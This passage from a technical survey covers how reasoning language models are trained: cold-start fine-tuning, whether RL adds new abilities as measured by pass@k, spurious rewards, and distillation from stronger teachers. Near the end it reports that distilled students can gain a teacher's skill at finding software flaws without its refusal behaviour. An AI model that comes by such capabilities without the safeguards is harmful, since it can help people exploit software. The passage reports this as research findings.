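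Some of this ability may have come from the starting model, which had already learned to reason at length. Zhang and colleagues had also kept only examples in which every use of Python succeeded. Their finished model recovered from a single failure 52.1 per cent of the time. After five failures in a row, it recovered 18.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for THINC. A model trained on error-free examples can therefore still learn to recover, although how well it learns seems to depend on the format.

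### Why a higher score after SFT can be a worse start

A model's score after SFT is an average over questions, but RL depends on how the successes are distributed among them. Suppose model A always solves 60 questions out of 100 and never solves the other 40, while model B has a 30 per cent chance of solving each one. A scores twice as high, but if RL samples eight answers to each question, all of A's groups are entirely right or entirely wrong, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. About 94 per cent of B's groups contain both right and wrong answers.

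Real models fall between these extremes, but SFT can move a model towards A if it strongly teaches one way of solving each problem. A low score may also mean only that the model has not yet learned to use a new format well. In the experiments below, accuracy fell after SFT in every case, and the results of the RL that followed varied widely.

| Experiment and test | Before SFT | After SFT | After SFT and RL | RL alone |
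|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 4B model, AIME 2025 | 72.7 | 54.6 | 85.0 | Curve only |
| Zhang and colleagues, 1.7B model, AIME 2025 | 38.3 | 19.0 | 59.6 | – |
| Hwang and colleagues, 4B model, five mathematics tests | 62.9 | 48.1 | 78.1 | – |
| Hwang and colleagues, 1.7B model, five mathematics tests | 30.2 | 18.1 | 42.8 | – |
| Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, VideoMME | 66.0 | 60.1 | 61.7 | 66.1 |
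| Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, MVBench | 67.1 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, VideoMMMU | 54.7 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 56.4 |

The mathematics models regained all they had lost and then improved further. Hwang and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter ASTER model themselves and measured a score of 84.6 per cent on the 2025 AIME, close to the reported 85.0.

Zhang and colleagues attribute their results to exploration, which they measure by entropy. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over several possible next tokens. It is 0.69 when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 when one has 0.99 and the other 0.01. The model that started from examples with at least nine uses of Python had higher entropy throughout RL and ended with the best accuracy.

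However, high entropy can reflect either several sensible approaches or noise, so more entropy is not always better. In Yan and colleagues' runs without a cold start, entropy rose sharply as accuracy collapsed.

In *SPEAR*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the training data went to SFT, using the rest for RL. They trained Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with reasoning traces by DeepSeek-V3.2, and raised the SFT share in steps of 10 per cent. Final accuracy was highest when 30 per cent of the problems, or about 2,250, went to SFT, and gradually declined at higher shares.

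They suggest that too much SFT makes the model copy its teacher and explore less during RL. But moving problems to SFT also left fewer for RL. With 90 per cent of the data in SFT, only 750 problems would have remained for RL. A test that varied the amount of SFT data but kept the RL problems fixed would separate the two effects. The best share for SFT probably also depends on the model and the data, so 30 per cent is not a general rule.

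### When RL does not repair the damage

The video results in the table are the clearest evidence against a cold start. The starting model was Qwen2.5-VL, which handles images and video as well as text, and the SFT examples were reasoning traces from an earlier project, Video-R1. After SFT followed by RL, the model scored lower than it originally had on all three tests. RL alone matched the original score on VideoMME and improved the other two.

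Liu, Zhuge and colleagues blame low-quality traces, which they say distorted a strong model and gave RL a poor starting point. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because they did not repeat the test with better traces.

The tasks may be part of the reason, because many questions about videos depend on seeing something correctly, and long reasoning adds little. VideoChat-R1, an existing model, scored 65.7 per cent on VideoMME when it answered directly and 63.9 per cent when it reasoned first. On VideoMMMU, which has more science and mathematics, reasoning raised its score from 52.3 to 55.7 per cent. But the cold start also slightly hurt performance on VideoMMMU, so unsuitable tasks cannot be the whole explanation.

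SFT can also help where RL on final answers is weak. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 348 difficult science questions from GPQA. SFT on the teacher's explanations reached 33.8 per cent on a separate set, compared with 29.3 per cent for GRPO and 32.8 per cent for Dr. GRPO. They suggest that the explanations pass on subject knowledge, while a model practising on multiple-choice questions can sometimes guess. The test set has only 198 questions, so the gap between SFT and Dr. GRPO is about two questions.

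### How LongCat's developers build cold-start data

Developers of large models now choose cold-start data with the later RL in mind. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes this choice in detail for a 560-billion-parameter model. The Chinese company Meituan designed the model for tasks that involve both reasoning and acting, such as searching the web, using software tools and repairing code.

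The team judges a cold-started model mainly by how well it performs on the tasks planned for RL and how varied its reasoning is, which people assess by reading samples. The team also measures pass@k on standard benchmarks, but only for reference.

| Area | Source of the examples | What the team keeps |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | A large existing collection | 210,000 samples selected for coverage and difficulty |
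| Software engineering | Records of real work from development platforms | Repairs that run reproducibly, fix the problem and leave other functions intact |
| Search | Synthetic examples and outputs from later RL | Searches that check every condition in the question |
| Tool use | Synthetic tasks in 33 areas | Attempts that reach the correct final state |

For general reasoning, the team measures difficulty by perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token. Averaging over a long trace can hide a short, difficult passage. Suppose a trace has ten passages of 512 tokens, and the loss per token is 0.2 in nine of them and 2.0 in the other. The trace's average loss is 0.38, so its perplexity is only 1.5, although the difficult passage has a perplexity of 7.4. The team therefore scores each trace by its hardest 512-token stretch.

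It then builds the set by repeatedly adding a trace that is far from those already chosen, giving more weight to difficult traces. The resulting set covers many kinds of problem while favouring material the model has yet to learn. Models trained on the 210,000 selected samples did better on several reasoning benchmarks than models trained on the full collection.

The tool-use examples include several correct ways to do each task. When an otherwise successful attempt contains a failed step, the team leaves the step in the text but excludes its tokens from the loss, so the model can learn what to do after a failure without learning to reproduce it. For software engineering, the team removes mistaken and redundant actions but keeps long debugging sessions and compresses their earlier steps.

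Search examples are scarce, so the team also reuses the model's attempts from later RL stages to make the set larger and more varied. Similarly, DeepSeek used R1-Zero's traces to cold-start DeepSeek-R1. In both cases, RL produces some of the data that prepare a model for RL, so each round of training can supply examples for another.

Meituan also began some of the preparation before the cold start by adding synthetic examples of planning and tool use to a late stage of pre-training. This raised pass@k on a test of customer-service tasks. The report documents current practice, but it does not compare the finished model with one trained without these examples or without a cold start, so it does not show how much either improved the finished model.

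### Training on both objectives at once

SFT and RL need not be separate stages. In Luong and colleagues' online self-training, each batch contains both written examples and correct answers that the model has just produced. For a question x with a written trace e and a sampled trace ê, the combined loss can be written as

loss = − log π(e | x) − r(x, ê) · log π(ê | x)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is ordinary SFT, and the second is the simple form of RL that STaR approximates. If every sampled answer is wrong, the second term is zero, but the model still learns from the written trace.

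This loss did better than SFT alone in all four comparisons but never better than a warm-up followed by RL. The gap was nearly 6 points for CodeLLAMA reasoning in ordinary language and less than half a point for Galactica. Luong and colleagues point out that online self-training does not use wrong answers and has no equivalent of a KL penalty. The result therefore reflects a weak form of RL and does not show that separate stages are better in general.

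Li and colleagues put the teacher's examples into the reward instead. Their method extracts the main steps from the teacher's trace and from the student's, such as equations in mathematics or pairs of verbs and objects in science. It then looks for the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order. If the teacher's trace has m steps, the student's has n and the shared series has L, the similarity is

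S = 2L / (m + n)

A correctly formatted answer receives a reward of A + 0.5·S, where A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and S measures how well the student's steps match the teacher's. In one chemistry problem, the teacher adds a methyl group, oxidises an alcohol and adds a carbon unit. The student takes the same first two steps but describes the third wrongly, so S is 4/6, or 0.67. Its final answer is correct, so the reward is 1.33. The same steps with a wrong final answer would have received 0.33, so RL can still distinguish between attempts when all of them reach wrong answers.

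Adding this similarity score to GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH from 71.4 to 73.8 per cent. Accuracy also depended on the weight used to balance the two parts of the reward. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 30.6 per cent with a weight of 0.5 and 28.4 per cent with a weight of 0 or 1. Rewarding similarity without correctness lowered its accuracy from 26.8 per cent before training to 25.4 per cent. The method inherently gives less credit to valid solutions that take a different route from the teacher's.

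### When a cold start helps

What the starting model can already do explains much of the disagreement between these experiments. Qwen2.5-VL could follow the required format from a prompt and answer many of the questions, so a cold start could add little and could do harm. The models that learned to reason in rounds or entirely in code were learning a method they would not easily have found through RL. A weak base model may need a cold start even for ordinary reasoning, although a large one can learn without it, as R1-Zero did.

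Cold-start examples also have to demonstrate the behavior RL is meant to develop. Zhang and colleagues' 4,000 solutions with frequent use of Python prepared the model for RL better than a set about five times as large in which each solution used Python at most once. Correct answers alone are therefore a poor guide to the quality of cold-start data, and a larger set can be worse if it teaches a habit that RL has to undo.

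A developer can check some of this before paying for a full RL run by measuring how often the model gives both right and wrong answers to the same training question, and whether its attempts differ in approach as well as wording. A short trial run would not reveal every problem, because RL can go wrong late, as it did in Yan and colleagues' test.

None of these experiments varies both the strength of the starting model and the quality of the examples, so they do not show how good the examples must be to help a strong model. What the model learned in pre-training may also limit the result, whichever cold-start examples are used.

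## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to solve problems that its base model could not solve at all, or only makes the model more likely to give correct answers that the base model already produced occasionally. If RL cannot add abilities, they have to come from pre-training or from example traces.

### Stating the question with pass@k

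A model that samples its answers gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so there is almost no problem it strictly could not solve. Researchers therefore compare models by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, at a large k, often between 128 and 1,024.

Suppose a test has 100 problems, which fall into three groups.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt on 60 problems | 10% | 70% |
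| Success per attempt on 10 problems | 2% | 0.1% |
| Success per attempt on 30 problems | 0% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 6.2% | 42.0% |
| pass@256 | 69.9% | 62.3% |

The model becomes nearly seven times as accurate on a single attempt, which matters to a user who sees only one answer. But it still solves none of the 30 problems it could not solve before, which is where a new ability would show up. On the ten hard problems, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 99 to 23 per cent.

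### Base models catch up over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same pattern in real models. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, other problems | pass@256, other problems |
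|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the other problems, most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points.

Yue and colleagues also compared published RL-trained models of up to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the RL-trained models led at small k but fell behind at large k. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a set of about 50 programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

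*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found similar evidence in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, choosing the most likely token at every step in both cases. With 64 random samples per problem, the base model solved all 29.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss at large k to problems on which the base model has a correct approach but usually takes a wrong one. RL can settle on the wrong approach before the model samples a correct answer. Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers per question, so a problem with a 2 per cent success rate would yield a correct answer in only 15 per cent of these groups of eight. In the other groups, the problem gives GRPO no training signal, while updates from other questions may make the correct approach even rarer.

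These training runs were short (450 steps in the table, compared to 10,400 for R1-Zero). Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with much more RL would eventually overtake the base model.

### Objections to pass@k

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that a large k rewards guessing when answers are numbers. A program that guessed uniformly among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would have a 64 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, the most that Yue and colleagues used on this test. A model's wrong answers are not uniform guesses, but the calculation shows why a single correct number is weak evidence that the model can solve the problem.

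The proposed replacement, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the answers are correct. With τ at 0.5, the model in the worked example scores zero before RL and 60 per cent afterwards. Cover@τ measures reliability, so it doesn't show whether the model could solve those 60 problems before RL.

Checking the reasoning is a more direct test. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts, and found at least one correct answer with sound reasoning for 24 of them. They found the same for five out of six of the hardest AIME problems, excluding one unclear case. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that most correct answers in a manually checked random sample had valid reasoning.

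*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches a different conclusion. It counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and uses an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, while the reasoning of the version trained with DAPO was consistently rigorous. The study covered five problem sets, whereas Yue and colleagues read solutions to only a few dozen problems. However, an automatic judge can make mistakes.

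Guessing probably inflates the base models' scores in mathematics, but it cannot explain the programming results, because a program that passes a full set of tests is almost never a lucky guess.

### Longer training in ProRL

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for longer and on more varied tasks in ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"). According to *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026), they reported progress on tasks that the base model did not solve even with many samples. If that result holds, the findings of Yue and colleagues apply to the training recipes they tested and not to RL in general.

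*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examined several RL-trained models, including ProRL v2, and attributed most of their gain to finishing within the length limit and to greater reliability. Between a tenth and a third of the gain came from problems that the base model never solved, but on which some of its attempts were cut off by the length limit. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the base models solved a little under half of the problems of this kind that the RL-trained models had solved.

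The RL-trained models still solved some problems that the base model did not. However, on 56 of 57 such problems where one step decided the result, the base model had written that step in some of its samples. RL may therefore have taught the model to carry a promising idea through to an answer. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition.

### A few decisive tokens

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that the RL-trained model's most likely next token differed from the base model's at about 4 per cent of positions in the text. Inserting the RL-trained model's choice at these positions, while the base model wrote everything else, recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from RL.

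The combination also had a higher pass@256 than the RL-trained model. RL had made that model's answers much less varied. Its 16 answers to an AIME problem had an average of 3.2 different openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model. The gain in accuracy evidently didn't require losing all of that variety.

The base model could write most of a successful solution but rarely made the decisive choices. Favouring text to which the base model already gave high probability was not enough to reproduce RL's gain on AIME consistently, so RL had taught the model something about which choices to make. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly describes RL as changing how often a model uses each of its existing strategies. It also found that RL's effect on the range of problems a model could solve varied with the training data, the test and the base model.

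### Random and wrong rewards

If RL mainly brings out existing abilities, a poor reward might sometimes be enough to improve a model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same mathematics questions and varied what earned a reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
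|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in the answer: each had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| An answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers chose questions on which the model's most common answer was incorrect and rewarded that answer. They suggest that many of these answers came from largely correct reasoning.

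Much of the gain came from something the model already did. Before RL, it wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers and then predicted the output, although it could not run the code. These answers were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 per cent. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", without RL, raised its score to 64.4 per cent, an increase about half as large as that from RL with correct rewards.

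The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent, because that model had no useful behaviour of this kind. Random or wrong rewards also improved Llama and OLMo models little, and made some worse.

Random rewards favour no answer on average, yet they change the model in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues trace this to GRPO's clipping. Clipping limits decreases in the probability of already likely tokens but not increases, so these tokens tend to become even more likely over many random updates. When the researchers removed clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others.

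Other researchers dispute how much of the gain clipping explains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sets out two competing accounts. The first is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. The second is that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that strong models outside the Qwen family can also improve. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that an unfamiliar prompt format probably lowered the Qwen model's starting score, in which case part of the gain only makes up for that reduction.

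*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the model's earlier training itself matters. It updated two versions of OLMo-2, from different points in training, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The results differed, so luck in which answers were rewarded cannot be the whole explanation.

The gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which was written after the training cutoffs of all these models. Weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. Under correct rewards, the use of code also rose at first, then declined as the model got better at reasoning in words. The experiment therefore shows that a higher score on an old test is poor evidence of a new ability, especially in a Qwen model, but it doesn't show that correct rewards teach nothing.

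### A test with known pre-training data

None of these experiments could establish exactly what data the base model had been trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training their own 100-million-parameter models entirely on generated arithmetic problems.

Each problem starts as a graph in which every quantity depends on others through addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The number of operations sets the difficulty. A template then turns the graph into a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or schools in a city. In one problem, the solver must work out that Evervale City has 16 medical schools, then solve x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22 to find that it has 2 high schools.

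With the generator, the researchers could control the length and setting of the problems at every stage of training. They removed exact duplicates across the training and test sets. Because the correct graph was known, a program could check each step. An attempt counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which addresses the objection that a correct answer might be a lucky guess.

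In the main experiment, pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then ran GRPO on problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

| Test problems | Base model | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solves nearly all within 128 attempts | pass@1 rises, but pass@128 does not, whichever range RL used |
| 11–14 operations | Solves some within 128 attempts | pass@128 rises after RL on 11–14 operations |
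| 15–20 operations | Solves almost none | pass@128 rises after RL on 11–14 operations |

The last row is the clearest evidence that RL can extend what a model can do. Its problems were longer than any in pre-training or in that round of RL, and the base model almost never solved them. Across the harder problems, RL on well-chosen questions raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. The gains disappeared when the RL questions were too easy or too far beyond the model's reach.

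A second experiment varied how much of the pre-training data came from one of two settings. Pre-training included problems with up to 20 operations in the first setting, but only the simplest problems, with two operations, in the second. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up none or 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data, RL did not transfer the longer reasoning to it. With 1 per cent, the model learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations in that setting. On the harder problems, many of its correct solutions had structures unlike those in the first setting's pre-training data.

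Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides have mostly tested different kinds of tasks. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming tasks, which pre-training covers heavily, while ProRL and similar studies found gains on synthetic tasks that pre-training barely covers. This explanation fits the evidence well, although it is based on experiments with very small models. In those experiments, RL also taught the model to combine known operations in longer chains, but did not teach it to use an operation it had never seen.

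*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* reaches a similar conclusion from simulated games, where the new ability was changing approach after a failure. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that contained a success with the new behaviour. RL strengthened the old habit when there were too few such groups, but with enough of them the model learned the new behaviour and applied it under other rules. The formula for predicting the outcome worked for training settings between those tested but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes, so developers cannot yet rely on it for large runs.

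### DeepSeek's evidence

*DeepSeek-R1* attributes much of R1-Zero's success to the base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from web pages and e-books that contained much mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. DeepSeek says this allowed the model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones.

Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model may also have learned indirectly from other AI systems. R1-Zero's large gains under RL therefore do not show that RL created its ways of reasoning from nothing.

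DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model that predates o1, with about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates. The resulting model, Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME and 18.1 per cent on the 2025 AIME, where the version with conventional instruction training scored 4.6 per cent. The 2025 result is more informative because the questions did not exist when Qwen released the base model.

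DeepSeek's claim that this base model had no exposure to reasoning traces is too strong. The model's release date rules out text from o1, but not solutions written by people or by earlier models. Luong and colleagues, for instance, were training on solutions from GPT-3.5-turbo in January 2024. The comparison also uses pass@1, so it cannot show whether the base model would have solved the same problems if given many attempts.

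DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed. It saw substantial gains only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and it advises researchers to use large base models when testing RL without SFT.

Size cannot be the only condition, because Qwen2-Math-7B is as small as one of the models that failed, and the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were far smaller. Qwen2-Math-7B's specialised training in mathematics may have given it enough early successes to learn from, while the failed models may have had too few on problems of AIME difficulty. DeepSeek does not report the failed models' success rates on the training questions, which would help to test this explanation.

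### What this implies for example traces

If RL only makes a base model's existing successes more common, the model has to learn any method it lacks from example traces. A cold start would then matter mainly for the additional problems it lets the model solve, so developers should judge it by pass@k as well as pass@1. Yue and colleagues suggest starting RL from a model already trained on a stronger model's traces, because that model produces better attempts for RL to reinforce.

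If RL can also combine known steps into longer solutions, the traces can be much simpler, because they would need to cover only the basic steps in each subject. In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, two-operation problems making up 1 per cent of pre-training were enough for RL to learn to do this.

They also compared training on worked examples with RL, using the same amount of compute for each. The examples were solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations. The model learned to predict these solutions during mid-training, an extra stage between pre-training and RL. The researchers counted each RL question, with its six sampled answers, as equivalent to about 20,000 tokens of mid-training.

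Examples were most useful for problems like those they demonstrated, and RL was most useful for going beyond them. On new problems with 11 to 14 operations, using 80 per cent of the budget for examples and 20 per cent for RL gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the model did better with most of the budget in RL, but including some examples still beat RL alone by 10.8 points.

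The pre-training data of real models are largely unknown, so Zhang and colleagues recommend sampling a model's answers to each question repeatedly and using RL on the questions it usually fails but sometimes solves. For questions it never solves, the model first needs worked examples or easier questions. They also recommend repeating the sampling during training, because the model becomes able to solve some of these questions as it improves.

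## Training on reasoning copied from stronger models

A model can learn a new method from another model that already has it. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) answers a set of questions, and developers fine-tune a weaker model (the student) on those answers. Some developers do no reinforcement learning (RL) afterward. Others use the copied traces as cold-start data for RL. DeepSeek, for example, made most of DeepSeek-R1's cold-start set from R1-Zero's traces.

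Distillation requires no access to the teacher's parameters, so a company can distil a competitor's model. In 2026 American and Chinese developers came into dispute over this practice, followed by their governments.

### What the student learns

The training objective is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), except that the teacher T writes the example y. Averaged over the answers T might give, the loss has two parts:

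E[ −log π(y | x) ] = H(T) + KL(T ‖ π), with y sampled from T(· | x)

Training the student cannot change H(T), the entropy of the teacher's answers, so it can lower the loss only by reducing the KL divergence, which brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student therefore also learns the teacher's mistakes, unless the developer filters them out.

Suppose a problem needs a method that the student uses in 1 per cent of its attempts and the teacher in 80 per cent. With 16 attempts per question, about 85 per cent of RL groups would not contain the method, so RL could not reinforce it in those groups, whereas four out of five distillation examples would demonstrate it.

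Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their RL-trained versions when allowed many attempts at each problem. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which stayed ahead of its base model even with many attempts. This suggests that the distilled model had learned ways of solving problems that the base model almost never produced.

### DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters

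DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for DeepSeek-R1. According to the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, it released them to give more people access to capable models that use less energy. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5 per cent.

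To find out whether RL alone could do as well, DeepSeek also trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science questions. The table compares the resulting model with the distilled model of the same size.

| Test | RL from the base model | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
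| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation outperformed RL on every test, by nearly 26 points on AIME. A better RL algorithm would probably not have closed that gap, since DAPO, which was developed on the same base model, reached 50 per cent.

However, DeepSeek did not apply RL to the distilled models, although it expected RL to improve them substantially. The comparison therefore covers each method alone and leaves out the combination that most developers would use. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, RL added more than 20 points to the AIME score of the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model.

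The comparison also leaves out the cost of training the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. A developer who can download a teacher or its traces can ignore this expense, but a company trying to build the strongest model has no stronger one to copy. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical choice for small models, but that advancing beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

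### A thousand examples or a million

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on just 1,000 traces. They began with about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and collected a trace for each from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model. They then narrowed the set in three steps:

1. They removed examples with errors or poor formatting.
2. They ran two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the questions and dropped any that either model answered correctly.
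3. They sorted the remaining questions into subjects, repeatedly picked a subject at random, and drew a question from it, favouring those with longer traces.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. The table gives AIME 2024 scores after training on this set and on other selections from the same collection.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
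| None | 26.7 |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety | 26.7 |
| 1,000 with the longest traces | 33.3 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 |
| 1,000 chosen by all three steps | 50.0 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 |

Training on the full set took more than 50 times as much computing time and gave a score 3.3 points higher, a difference of one problem on a test of 30 problems with one answer to each. Careful selection beat random selection by four problems, which is more convincing but still uncertain. Muennighoff and colleagues raised the final score to 56.7 per cent by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning too early.

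Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *LIMO* ("less is more") with 817 examples and the same starting model. They searched a very large pool for problems that strong models rarely solved, then chose solutions that included explanations of the steps and checks of the work. Their model scored 57.1 per cent on AIME, compared with 6.5 per cent for a model trained on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a collection of mostly short solutions. They argue that the starting model had already learned the mathematics in pre-training, and that fine-tuning only had to demonstrate how to use it in long solutions.

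That explanation fits the evidence about RL and existing abilities. It also suggests a limit, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already learned a great deal of mathematics before it was trained on reasoning traces, and a thousand examples could not have taught that material to a weaker model. A thousand examples also did not match the results of DeepSeek's 800,000, which took a base model of the same size to 72.6 per cent. The teachers and starting models differed too, so the amount of data does not explain the whole gap.

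*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) tested these choices more systematically, in over 1,000 experiments. The researchers split dataset creation into stages, such as finding questions, filtering them and choosing a teacher. At each stage they built alternative sets of about 31,600 examples, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set and kept the approach that worked best.

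Several results went against common practice:

- A few good sources of questions worked better than a mixture of many.
- Sampling up to 16 answers to the same question was an effective way to enlarge the set.
- Discarding answers that failed a correctness check brought no significant benefit.
- QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it scored lower on the benchmarks.

The final set had 1.2 million examples, with 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. OpenThinker3-7B, the model trained on it, scored 53 per cent on the 2025 AIME, 15.3 percentage points more than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. So more data kept helping at 7 billion parameters, whereas the two small-data studies used a model more than four times as large.

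The finding about teachers means that a developer cannot choose a teacher by its place in a ranking of models, because the choice depends on how well the student can learn from the teacher's way of writing. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiments, in which traces that used Python frequently made the best cold start, are consistent with this.

### Why companies hide the full trace

The final answer to a hard problem may be one number, while the reasoning trace contains the attempts, checks and corrections that led to it. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for showing users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. DeepSeek, by contrast, shows R1's reasoning in full, and its licence expressly allows others to train models on the output.

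OpenAI has since measured how much a student gains from the full text. The experiment appears in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, and is described in detail in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). The teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, and it worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of the student on the summaries that users can see and another on the full traces, then gave both a light round of RL and tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks.

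| Test, with the largest reasoning budget | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before RL | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after RL | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before RL | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after RL | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Full traces were the better cold start on both tests. RL increased their advantage from 6.4 to 9.8 points on ExploitBench and reduced it from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro.

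The ranking reversed when the students had a smaller token budget. The results in the table used a budget of about 520,000 tokens, by a weighted count. With about 16,000, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 per cent on ExploitBench after RL, and the student trained on long reasoning scored 13.6 per cent, probably because a student that has copied long reasoning runs out of tokens before reaching an answer.

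OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces limits the transfer of skills, and it plans to repeat the test with other students and training methods. The conclusion is reasonable for large budgets. But OpenAI published no scores for a student trained by RL alone, and the student trained on summaries also improved greatly during RL, so it is unclear how much that student learned from the summaries.

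OpenAI also presents this as a safety problem, because a student model can learn its teacher's ability to find software flaws without also learning to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes the same argument and adds a commercial one, that a competitor can gain capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. But Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that leading laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models.

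### Whether DeepSeek-R1 learned from OpenAI's models

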